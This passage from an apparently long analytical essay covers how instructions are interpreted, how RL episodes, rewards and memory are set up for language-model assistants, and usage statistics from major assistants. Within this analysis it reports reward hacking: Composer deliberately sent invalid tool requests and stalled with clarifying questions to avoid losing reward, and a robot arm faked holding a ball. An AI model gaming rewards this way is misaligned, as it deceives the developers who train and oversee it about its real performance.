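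Some systems understand the description better than others. Robot models that take camera images and an instruction have often done well on tests without using the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports a model that reached for the salad dressing in nearly the same way when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions had a success rate of 44.6 per cent across 24 tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one trained with them. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) attributes the problem to benchmarks that give each arrangement of objects only one task, so a model can tell what to do from the image alone. When Hou and Zhao varied the task but kept the arrangement fixed, extra training raised success from 0 to 90 per cent on a single task but only to 28 per cent on many. Some models do respond to parts of an instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action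 Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two recent models reacted strongly to changed directions but little to the names of objects that weren't there.

Language models are much better with words, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are surely right that a language model would not mistake an explosion for a rescue. It would also recognize (b) as a request for a draft, and could probably work out (c) from the inbox and the owner's edits. Yudkowsky does not dispute that an AI could understand such things. In a note added in 2024, he wrote that his parable concerns how much a superintelligence would have to value, not what it could understand. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) draws a related distinction between an AI that understands human values and a function that people can use to find the value of any outcome, since the AI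 might lie about what it understands or stay silent.

The claim that the description settles success is the weakest of the three. The explosion that throws her out satisfies "Get my mother out of that building". Two rude lines satisfy "Draft a reply to this complaint", and several different batches of work satisfy "Do the same for the others". In each case, a sensible helper fills in something the sentence leaves out, and the quality of the result depends on that addition. The argument from language therefore depends on the interpreter. Short instructions are enough if the system has good judgement and uses it, but it has to get that judgement from somewhere other than the instructions.

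For a language model, much of it comes from training, which itself uses rewards. Nobody has to write a reward for this particular complaint, which is an improvement on the Lego experiment. But developers do reward the underlying model, often for responses that people approve of, and a system can earn approval without doing the task. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves cite a robot arm that learned to hover in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding a ball. They worry less about the language model inside an agent, partly because it receives no information that its outputs drive actions. That reason is weaker now that developers train models to act as agents.

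### Command, evidence or advice

How much an assistant should add to an instruction depends on how we interpret the instruction. If we treat it as a *command*, it is a condition to meet as stated. Temporal logic and reward machines work this way, and the approach suits limits such as "don't send anything before I have read it". The person who gave the instruction can check whether the assistant obeyed, and the assistant should not decide that she didn't mean it.

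An instruction can also be evidence of what the speaker wants. *Masked IRL* (2025) treats "Stay away" this way. The instruction doesn't specify what to avoid, so the method gives a language model a person's demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. If the person detours around the table, the model can infer "Stay away from the table".

Bayes' rule gives this inference a general form. The probability that a speaker wants something, given her words, is proportional to how likely she was to want it beforehand times how likely she would be to use those words if she did. For (c), suppose the assistant starts with a 60 per cent chance that the owner wants replies to the remaining complaints and a 40 per cent chance that she wants to write to every guest who lost a room. Just after discussing a complaint, she might say "the others" half the time if she meant the complaints,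 but only a tenth of the time if she meant the guests. The products are 0.30 and 0.04, so the probability that she means the complaints is 0.30/0.34, or about 88 per cent. Whether that is high enough to go ahead without asking depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

This reading is both useful and risky because evidence can support conclusions that go beyond the words or even contradict them. It lets the assistant reject the explosion, but it would also let an assistant write a warm apology when the owner had asked for a refusal, because it thought she would be happier with an apology.

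Finally, an instruction can be *advice on method*, with the task defined elsewhere. In *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) give a game-playing agent tips that don't add up to a full procedure. One part of the agent picks the tip that best fits the current situation, and another follows it for a few steps before the first part picks again. The game's own reward still defines success. On a text-heavy benchmark, this worked better than giving the agent every tip at once. If the owner writes "Fix the bug, I think it's in the calendar code" and the fault turns out to be in the payment code, an assistant should treat her guess as this kind of tip.

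The right reading is often not clear from the wording. Suppose she adds "keep it short" to her request for a reply. She may be setting a limit, showing that she finds the complaint petty, or passing on her experience that long replies provoke more letters. A four-paragraph draft that would calm the guest fails if she set a limit, but could be the best answer if she was only offering advice. A developer who trains an assistant on such requests has to choose one reading, or a mixture, before the reward model can score a draft.

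## How the training of language-model assistants divides their work into episodes

Before a reward model can score a response, the developer has to decide what counts as one action and when the episode ends. A language model writes one token at a time, but a program may run its output as a command, and a person may reply to it. Some researchers have therefore treated each token as an action, while others have used the whole response or each turn in a longer exchange.

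### One bug fix, written three ways

The table applies each formulation to request (a), the double-booking bug, with the same pass-or-fail test as before.

| | Whole response | Token | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt, with the request and the faulty code | The prompt and every token so far | The conversation, the files and the running site, of which the model sees only part |
| Action | A complete fix | The next token | A complete message, often a command to open a file or run a test |
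| Transition | The episode ends | The new token joins the text | The command runs and its output comes back |
| Reward | 1 or 0 from the test | 1 or 0 after the last token, 0 before it | 1 or 0 when the model hands in its fix, perhaps with small rewards for progress |
| Objective | The expected reward of one response | The expected reward at the end of the text | The expected discounted sum of rewards over all turns |

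Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call the MDP "degenerate" when the whole response is a single action, because its horizon is one step. The model has no later decisions to plan for. Developers trained the early chat assistants this way, using a reward model that had learned from people's preferences.

Treating each token as an action looks very different but often leads to the same training. The logarithm of a fix's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens:

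log P(fix) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

A method that weights the whole fix by one score therefore weights every token by that score. The two formulations produce different results only when a method gives some tokens more credit than others.

The turn version is a POMDP in which the model can open the calendar code, run the test, see it fail and try something else. In the whole-response version, it has to write its fix from the code in the prompt. Results are also less predictable in the turn version, because a guest may book a room between two commands and the model never sees the payment company's servers.

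Episodes have become much longer as developers have moved to training over multiple turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods assign credit, Zhang (2026) estimates that a response to a primary-school maths problem takes about 500 tokens. Agents that use tools commonly take between 10 and 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Silver and Sutton's April 2025 description of episodes as short is therefore partly out of date. But a longer episode still usually covers one task that somebody specified before it began.

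### Four attempts and one update

A popular training method, *group-relative policy optimization* or GRPO, shows what information such an episode supplies. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network by having the model attempt the same prompt several times and comparing the results. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

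A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four fixes for the booking site, and the test gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the tokens of the two working fixes more likely and those of the two failed ones less likely. The method also limits how much each update can gain by changing a token's probability, which keeps training stable.

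If only one fix had worked, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all four had worked, every reward would have equalled the mean and the rewards would have taught the model nothing. (Zhang gives a version of the formula without the standard deviation. Its advantages in the first case would be half as large, with the same signs.)

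Nothing that happens after the four episodes affects this calculation. A thorough fix and a quick one both get +1 if they pass the test, because the requests that the thorough fix would make easier belong to other episodes or to none. Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier copy of the model, but this penalty doesn't account for later consequences either.

The comparison also depends on resets, because the four attempts are comparable only if they start from the same state. A developer can easily reset a folder of code, but can't send four different replies to the same angry guest and see which one calms her. To use GRPO on the consequences of request (b), the developer therefore needs either a model of the guest or a judge who predicts her reaction.

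Long episodes are also difficult because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model chooses a wrong command at turn 3 and the fix fails despite sixty sensible moves afterwards, training makes those moves less likely along with the wrong command. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a reward of 1 or 0, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than with a single turn. Some agents trained this way have become repetitive.

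Developers can instead score each step separately, which makes every click or command its own small problem. MONA does something similar as a safety measure. But separate scores can miss how the steps depend on one another. In *ODYSSE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent that starts from a vague request, such as for "any hotels" in New York, works through an app, infers what the user wants and recommends something. They give each step its own GRPO advantage, then add a bonus, shared by all the steps, for an inference that follows from reliable earlier actions and leads to a good recommendation. An early click can then get credit for a recommendation several steps later, as long as both belong to the same recorded episode.

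### Episodes that end with an answer or a sale

In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to answer questions by searching and reading the web. Their formulation combines the token version with tools, so each token is an action, but the state also includes the search results. An episode starts with a set of instructions and a question. Whenever the model finishes a turn, a program checks whether it has written a tool request or an answer. After a valid tool request, the results are added to the text and the model continues. An answer ends the episode and earns a reward based on its quality. All other rewards are 0.

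The episode also ends if the model writes an invalid tool request, uses up its ten turns or reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens. None of these endings depends on whether the user has what she needs. When the researchers tested the agent, they let it continue after an invalid request, and its accuracy rose. This change and three changes to the training, one of which replaced a word-overlap score with a language model as judge, together raised the share of correct answers on 1,176 test questions from 61.4 to 71.1 per cent.

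If the guesthouse owner asked such an agent which linen supplier delivers on Sundays, the episode would end when the agent named one. A follow-up question about prices would fall outside the episode, and so would her discovery in August that the supplier is unreliable. Leaving these out matters little for a factual question with a known answer, but it matters more if she is using the answer to decide something.

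Training may need tens of thousands of conversations, so many developers have a language model play the user. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a sales agent for a food-delivery company. The agent phones restaurants to recruit them to a paid campaign and couriers to enrol them in a bonus scheme. For each episode, the program draws a new simulated person with a background, a manner of speaking and three to six hidden concerns, which for a restaurant owner might include the cost. The agent sees only the conversation. The episode ends when the person accepts or refuses, and the agent receives a reward of +1 for an acceptance and −1 for a refusal.

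The simulator also scores the person's willingness after each turn. By rule, the score can rise substantially only when the agent resolves one of the hidden concerns, and it falls when the agent promises too much. The training method uses these changes to correct the credit for individual turns. A remark that made the person more willing gets some positive credit even if the call ended in refusal, which is not possible under ordinary GRPO.

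In a preliminary test, showing the agent the hidden concerns raised acceptance far more than giving it sixteen attempts without them. The researchers therefore let a copy of the model see the concerns during training, and taught the ordinary version, which saw only the conversation, to imitate that copy. The resulting small models matched or beat several much larger ones available at the time.

This set-up trains the agent to find out what someone has not said, but each person exists for only one call, and their concerns are fixed before it starts. If a merchant regrets the campaign a month later, that can't lower the agent's score, except insofar as the penalty for over-promising already accounts for such regret. The guesthouse owner, by contrast, will still remember a bad reply after the conversation ends.

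Simulated users may also differ from real ones in ways that training exploits. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that an agent could become very good at serving simulated users while moving away from what real people need. Better simulators seem to help. In a GRPO experiment in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), simulators that had received extra training produced better assistants than simulators that were only prompted. However, *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that withholding parts of users' replies from the agent during training served reticent users no better than training with full replies.

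### What lasts from one session to the next

Once developers release an assistant, its sessions are less separate than its training episodes were. The most immediate link is the *context*, the text the model receives as input when it writes. Within a session, this usually includes the conversation so far, but a long job can produce more text than the context can hold. In *Agent-R1* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the environment can rebuild the context at every step by keeping the whole history, selecting the relevant parts or writing a summary. If a summary of the guesthouse owner's complaint thread omitted her edits to the first reply, the context would no longer show what "do the same" meant, even though no episode had ended.

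Stored memory connects a session to earlier ones whose transcripts are no longer in the model's input. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT began saving short notes in 2024, usually when a user asked it to remember something. Since 2025, a background process has also drawn information from past conversations. The 2026 version revises notes as time passes, so a trip planned for July is later recorded as one the user took in July. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that, in OpenAI's own results, factual recall rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3, and accuracy over time from 52.2 to 75.1.

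Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, also called dreaming, that runs on a schedule between sessions. The process finds recurring mistakes and shared preferences and reorganizes the agents' notes. The legal-software company Harvey reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks in its tests after they began remembering workarounds for particular file types and tools.

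An assistant with such a memory counts as learning online in Meinert and colleagues' sense, but that doesn't mean anyone trained it to keep good notes. OpenAI describes rewarding a model for using remembered facts correctly, but as part of an evaluation, not as a training method. Anthropic presents dreaming as a way to improve stored notes. A model can use such notes well because of its general ability to read and follow text, even if no reward ever depended on a note from an earlier session.

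*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor periodically retrains its model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. The company turns those reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version about every five hours. It uses real users rather than simulated ones because it finds people much harder to simulate than computers. In a comparison on live traffic, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

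Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its rewards. The training program at first discarded attempts with invalid tool requests, so the model learned to make such requests deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it had not written. The developers corrected both problems. The second would have been hard to spot from a single conversation, because asking a question before a risky edit is often right.

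This retraining takes into account what happens after the model's reply, but usually only soon after, because most user reactions arrive within an hour. Jackson and colleagues are still adapting the method to longer jobs with less frequent feedback. The retraining also changes a model that many people share. If most programmers like short explanations, the next version may give short explanations to a guesthouse owner who needs long ones, unless her stored preferences override this.

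### Rewarding a note for what happens later

Researchers have started to train models to use memory across sessions. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a progression from memory systems with hand-written rules, to systems that learn some of their operations, to systems in which reinforcement learning shapes the whole process. *Memory-R2* (2026) explains that this training is difficult because the value of storing something appears only in later tasks. If the assistant notes a guest's allergy in March and uses the note in June, training can reward the note for that use only if some part of the calculation covers both months.

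*Learning to Remember* (2026) deals with this by training note-writing and question-answering sessions in the same run. The reward for a note-writing session is the average success of the later answers, plus 0.5 times the fraction of its memory commands that were valid. If the model later answers three of four questions correctly and all the commands were valid, the reward for each note-writing session is 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. A session that stored nothing useful gets the same 0.75 as the one that recorded the decisive fact, so the credit problem from GRPO recurs on a larger scale.

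One result at the end of dozens of sessions gives very little guidance about individual notes. *MemBuilder* (2026) therefore tests the memory after each session, using questions that a stronger model generated about that session and its links to earlier ones. This gives more frequent feedback, but it rewards the assistant for remembering what the stronger model's questions cover. They might cover which discount the owner offered but miss that she always removes the word "unfortunately" from a draft.

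Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, reward the agent for success in the task itself. Their shopping tasks consist of six linked sessions, and the program clears the transcript between them. The agent can keep files, so it has to write down the customer's requirements and its earlier purchases to use them later. They trained one model on these tasks together with coding, web research and machine-learning projects. Its success rate at shopping rose from 11.6 to 97.1 per cent, and its average over all four kinds of task rose from 17.4 to 54.4.

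A rival method that learned to summarize its context did just as well at shopping, with 97.5 per cent, but averaged 48.0 overall. The files helped more in the other tasks. The model also learned to use them for more than the notes that the program required whenever it replaced the context. It stored, retrieved and used additional information in 8.0 per cent of episodes early in training and in 20.9 per cent by the last quarter.

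So training can reward good use of memory, in this case by combining six sessions into one episode with a workspace that lasts until the episode ends. Training gives no reward for a note that would help only in a seventh session.

Another approach resets the environment to a starting state after each attempt at a task but keeps the agent's memory. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the agent attempts the same task several times, and the full transcript stays in its context. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) adds the discounted rewards of later attempts to the return of earlier actions.

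This can make it worthwhile to use one attempt to explore. Suppose a quick guess succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while exploring never succeeds at once but raises the chance of success on the next attempt to 90 per cent. If the program scores each attempt alone, guessing is better on the first. If it adds up the rewards from two attempts, exploring first earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.6 for guessing twice. White's formula separates the reset from the zero discount, and here the reset remains but rewards count across it. Such training could teach an assistant to explore an unfamiliar booking system, but it could not teach the assistant that a careless experiment may leave the owner with a broken system.

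### A simulated month

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), a benchmark from Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, comes much closer to the guesthouse owner's month than a test made of isolated requests does. Its 200 tasks cover ten areas of everyday life, such as travel, renovation and disputes over rent. The median task lasts 29 simulated days, and the longest lasts about 111. The assistant works with imitations of 22 services, including email, a calendar and a bank.

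A clock moves each task forward through a script of events. Users' messages make up only about 30 per cent of these. Notifications and reports from the services account for another 50 per cent, and the other 20 per cent are silent changes, such as a flight delay that nobody announces. A silent change doesn't give the assistant a turn, so the assistant can discover it only by checking again when something else does.

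In one example, a user plans a trip to Japan with his parents. His mother's passport expires too soon, his diabetic father needs a doctor's letter to carry insulin on board, and a scammer has sent an email asking for a visa fee. The user mentions none of this in his request. The assistant has to find the problems in the background material and remember them until the trip is over.

Programs check what the assistant actually did, including its bookings, emails, notes and replies. Each task has a median of 58 checks, and those for safety and for consistency over the whole period count most. The score is the weighted share of checks that the assistant passes, so 30 does not mean that it completed 30 per cent of the tasks. Seven models averaged as follows over three runs of each task:

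| Model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.1 |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the middle of 2026. The pattern of failures may persist even as scores change. Of the checks tied to particular stages of a task, Claude Opus 5 passed 52.0 per cent in the first third and 37.7 per cent in the last third, and every other model declined by a similar amount. Yet tasks that spanned more days were not harder overall, with a correlation of only 0.02 between length and score. The models seem to have had more trouble keeping earlier commitments consistent with new events than with the passage of time itself.

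Some of the low scores may reflect strict marking. The models wrote notes, though rarely in the specific, linked form the checks required, and a real user might have found some of those notes good enough. But a model that missed a delayed flight failed by any standard.

A task like this is still formally episodic. Each one has a fixed starting world, a script of events, a set of checks and an end, and every run takes place in its own isolated copy of that world. A developer could use the same design for training, since the checks supply a reward and the program can restart the month as often as GRPO requires. The earlier estimate that 400 months with one owner would take more than thirty years applies to real months. A simulated month lasts only as long as the model takes to complete its turns, about 210 per run for Claude Opus 5.

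The longer episode still matters because request (d) fits inside it. A check on Friday can show whether the assistant kept its promise, and an unannounced change can test whether it looked at the mail. The scripted messages can include the owner's cancellation on Wednesday. Training on such month-long episodes could reward the assistant for keeping track of the promise, the mail and the cancellation.

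The script's messages are fixed in advance, so the simulated owner can't react to the assistant's work, for example by handing over more of her correspondence after a good week or taking it back after a bad one. A language model could play the owner, though the usual doubts about simulated users would apply. The run would still end on the last day, so the assistant would not be penalized for a shortcut that caused trouble only afterwards.

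Cursor's retraining has almost the opposite limits. Its users are real, and no program resets their code after an edit, so an edit's effects last as long as the code does. But the reward usually depends on what happens in the first hour. If an edit causes a failure three weeks later, the user's complaint will probably count against whichever version of Composer is then being used to fix it.

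## What people ask assistants to do, and how it changes

Anyone who scripts a simulated month has to decide what the user will ask for. The natural guide is what people already ask, and the companies that run the big assistants have published a good deal about this since 2025. A language model usually sorts a sample of messages into categories, and the researchers mostly see only the totals. Their results depend on the categories they chose as well as on what people wrote.

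### How a request becomes a statistic

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by topic and by whether they concern work. Its *Signals individual data*, a regularly updated collection of figures on these messages, also distinguishes three purposes. Users are *Asking* when they want information or clarification, *Doing* when they want ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task, and *Expressing* when they share a view or feeling without wanting information or action. The guesthouse owner is Doing when she requests a draft reply to a complaint, but would be Asking if she wanted to know whether her refund policy was unusually strict.

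Other researchers match requests to O\*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into some 19,000 tasks and groups those into 332 broader work activities, such as responding to customers. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o match each conversation with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to these activities twice, once for the *user goal* (what the person is trying to get done) and once for the *AI action* (what the assistant does to help). If someone asks for help repairing a boiler, the repair is the user goal and explaining it is the AI action. In 40 per cent of conversations, the goals and actions had no activity in common, so a count of what assistants do is a poor guide to what people want.

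The labels are also rough. When two people labelled the same conversations, their agreement was 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between people and GPT-4o was 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues attribute this to unclear boundaries between activities, which leave many conversations with no single right label.

### Different products, different trends

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a 2025 study of a random sample of messages from consumer accounts from May 2024 to June 2025. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent to over 70 per cent.

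The Signals data run from July 2024 to September 2026. Practical advice is now the most common kind of request, at 28.1 per cent, while coding help has fallen to 4.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Looking things up now accounts for about a fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Practical advice, writing and looking things up therefore still make up about 70 per cent of use. Work requests have fallen from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*).

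Signals starts from a higher figure than the 2025 study, 51.6 per cent compared with 47, which suggests that the two don't count work in quite the same way. Joining the two series would therefore be misleading, because work use would appear to recover from below 30 per cent in mid-2025 (the 2025 study) to 32.2 per cent in September 2026 (Signals).

Some of the decline in coding may come from programmers switching products. Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Among the US work messages it includes, making decisions is the largest category, at 21.6 per cent. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that requests for advice rose from 5.5 to 9.0 per cent in a year.

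*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found the opposite trend in writing in Microsoft's office assistant, M365 Copilot Chat. Over 114 days in the summer of 2025, use shifted from looking things up to drafting and polishing text. The decline in writing in the other product was measured over a different period.

In its January 2026 report, Anthropic counted over 3,000 different work tasks in Claude conversations from November 2025. The ten most common made up 24 per cent of the sample. In its next report, based on 1 million conversations, Anthropic (2026) found that their share had fallen to 19 per cent by February 2026. Coding had partly moved from the Claude.ai website to the API, which developers use to build Claude into other software. Coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, partly because some students were on holiday, and personal use had risen from 35 to 42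 per cent. On the API, the top ten tasks' share rose from 28 per cent in August 2025 to 33 per cent in February 2026.

Almost every task in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier sample. People were spreading their requests more evenly over known tasks. But requests are sorted into the tasks that O\*NET lists, so even a new kind of request would be put in an existing category.

Some changes reverse within days, and researchers who sample only a single week can easily mistake them for a trend. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, which draws on continuous sampling, personal conversations rise from about 35 per cent on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Requests for recipes peak at 6 p.m. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

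### More variety overall, less from each person

*Entropy* sums up the variety of requests in one number. Roughly speaking, it is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which category a request belongs to, if the questions are as well chosen as possible. If the categories' shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in *bits* is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose the owner sends four kinds of request equally often. Two yes-or-no questions always identify the kind, so the entropy is 2 bits. If half her requests are of one kind, a quarter of another and an eighth of each of the others, the entropy is 1.75 bits, because the most common kind takes only one question to identify. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the *perplexity*, which is the number of equally common kinds that would give the same entropy. It is 4 in the first case and about 3.4 in the second.

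Tomlinson and colleagues analysed a random sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. The number of user goals needed to cover 75 per cent of activity rose from 20 in the first month to 28 in the last. Over the nine months, entropy rose by about 0.5 bits, equivalent to a rise of about 40 per cent in perplexity.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that people used Copilot for a narrower range of things as they got to know it, even though overall use shifted from simple lookups towards text generation. They followed about 12,000 users from April to September 2024 and compared them with a random sample of some 175,000 conversations. GPT-4o-mini classified each conversation by one of nine intents and one of thirty subject areas. In the random sample, simple lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 per cent and text generation rose from 6.1 to 11.6 per cent.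 Individual users changed much less. Between the first and last quarters of a person's active days, the number of different intents and subjects fell by roughly 10 to 30 per cent.

Both findings can hold because the variety of all requests depends on how varied each person's requests are and how much people differ from one another. Suppose that in January every user splits their requests evenly between lookups and finding websites. The entropy of each person's requests is 1 bit, and so is the entropy of all requests combined. By September every user makes only one kind of request, but newcomers have added translation and essay-writing, and all four kinds are equally common overall. The entropy of each person's requests has fallen to 0, while that of all requests combined has risen to 2 bits. Something similar but milder happened with Copilot, where people who joined later behaved differently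 from those who joined earlier.

A company that watched only its totals could therefore see growing variety while most of its customers settled into habits. But this narrowing may not be general. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) measured the diversity of each participant's topics with an index, which rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. Part of that rise could come from people chatting more often. On Claude.ai, the top ten tasks made up 20.7 per cent of use among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, compared with 22.2 per cent among newer users. These figures compare different people at one time, and those who found few uses for Claude may have left before six months.

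The same arithmetic can measure how far apart two groups are. Take the distributions P and Q and average them to get a mixture, M. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the two groups:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

The divergence is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Suppose one group always asks for code, while the other asks for code half the time and explanations the other half. The mixture is three-quarters code and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The groups' own entropies are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the divergence is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31.

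Hicke and Tomlinson used this measure to compare Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. WildChat's mix of intents was closer to that of Copilot's most active users (a divergence of 0.26) than to that of its least active users (0.34). WildChat also contains many prompts that follow identical templates and look like automated jobs. Developers have used WildChat to train models and build benchmarks, but those who treat it as a sample of the general public will probably give too much weight to heavy users.

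### Bigger jobs and fewer instructions

Requests in the same category can take very different amounts of work. Fixing a bug, for example, may take five minutes or a week. For *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate how long each Codex request would take an experienced person without AI. Their sample was 0.1 per cent of the individual users who let OpenAI train on their data.

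| Share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

These figures count each user's largest request of the month, so they can rise just because people use Codex more. If one request in fifty is an eight-hour job, a user's chance of being counted is 2 per cent with one request and 26 per cent with fifteen. Even so, a twelvefold rise in five months probably also reflects some growth in the size of the jobs people request. Users also tend to start a session with their biggest request. The first request was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

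Anthropic's June report describes a similar change. Most Claude sessions were conversations a year earlier, but a growing share are now long agent tasks. The form of a session depends heavily on which product people use. In the median chat that produced a blog post or article, the person and Claude went back and forth 13 times. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The length of an episode can therefore vary a great deal even when people want the same thing.

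Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four exchanges, and each prompt set off around ten actions, sometimes over 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20 per cent.

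Sessions vary enormously in how much computing they use. In *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed two weeks of records from a large platform for general-purpose agents, covering 948,400 sessions and 11.7 million requests. A *request* is one call to the model, and a single instruction from a user can set off dozens. The median session had two requests, but the 5 per cent of sessions with the most requests accounted for 56.1 per cent of the total. Those sessions averaged about 138 requests each, and the rest averaged fewer than six. A test set that drew sessions at random would therefore consist mostly of short ones and include few of the long ones, where the agents do most of their work.

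On the same platform, 35.8 per cent of tasks started without a message from a user. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. As agents do more for each instruction and start more tasks on a schedule, a record of what people type describes less of what the agents do.

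### Matching a benchmark to its users

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (October 2026), Slinko, Golubev and Titov of the software company JetBrains checked whether a coding benchmark resembles real use. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. They collected 4,782 sessions in which programmers worked with an agent, containing about 14,000 user messages. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning or explaining code. Three different models agreed on about 76 per cent of the labels, though the researchers had no human labels to test them against.

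They compared the sessions with SWE-Bench Pro, in which each task is one detailed description of a change to a software project. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8 per cent of its tasks, but made up only about 45 per cent of the programmers' messages. The other messages asked the agent to explain code, answer general questions, plan, review, reorganize code or run commands. People also switched between kinds of request within a session, for example from requesting a feature to asking how the existing code worked.

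Slinko and colleagues compared three distributions: the number of messages in a session, the types of task, and the order of tasks, meaning which type follows which. Each gets a match of 1 minus its divergence, and the overall score is

100 × (length match × type match × order match)^(1/3)

SWE-Bench Pro scored 0 because the researchers kept only sessions with at least three messages, about a third of the total, while every benchmark task has exactly one. This made the length match 0, and because the overall score is a product that includes it, that was 0 too. About half of the original sessions had a single message, so the benchmark would have scored higher against the full sample.

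To bring the benchmark closer, they had a language model split each description into three messages, which the agent received in turn. This worked for 700 of the 731 tasks. They then added questions about the code to some tasks, and chose the number and position of these questions to maximize the score:

| Version | Length match | Type match | Order match | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split into three messages | 49.1 | 74.0 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
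| Split, with questions added | 84.0 | 81.5 | 68.8 | 77.8 |

They ran four models on the original and split tasks. Splitting roughly doubled the cost of solving a task but did not consistently change how often the models succeeded. Most differences in success rate were no larger than those between repeated runs of the same model. These results suggest that the original benchmark is misleading about how much effort the work takes, but perhaps not about how often agents complete it. The split messages were fixed in advance, so the experiment could not test how well an agent copes with a user who reacts to its work.

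The remaining mismatch is harder to remove. Planning and code review are common in real sessions, but Slinko and colleagues say it is unclear how a program could check them. They therefore left such requests out, so the benchmark still favours work that comes with a test.

There is also no single correct mix of requests for a benchmark to match. Three public collections of coding sessions differed from the JetBrains sessions and from one another, and commands to run something dominated one of them. Slinko and colleagues therefore want benchmark developers to state which users each benchmark represents and when the requests were measured, because the mix shifts as products and models change. They also warn that matching frequencies leaves little room for rare requests, including dangerous ones such as a command that destroys data, and recommend testing those separately.

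### Requests that never reach the logs

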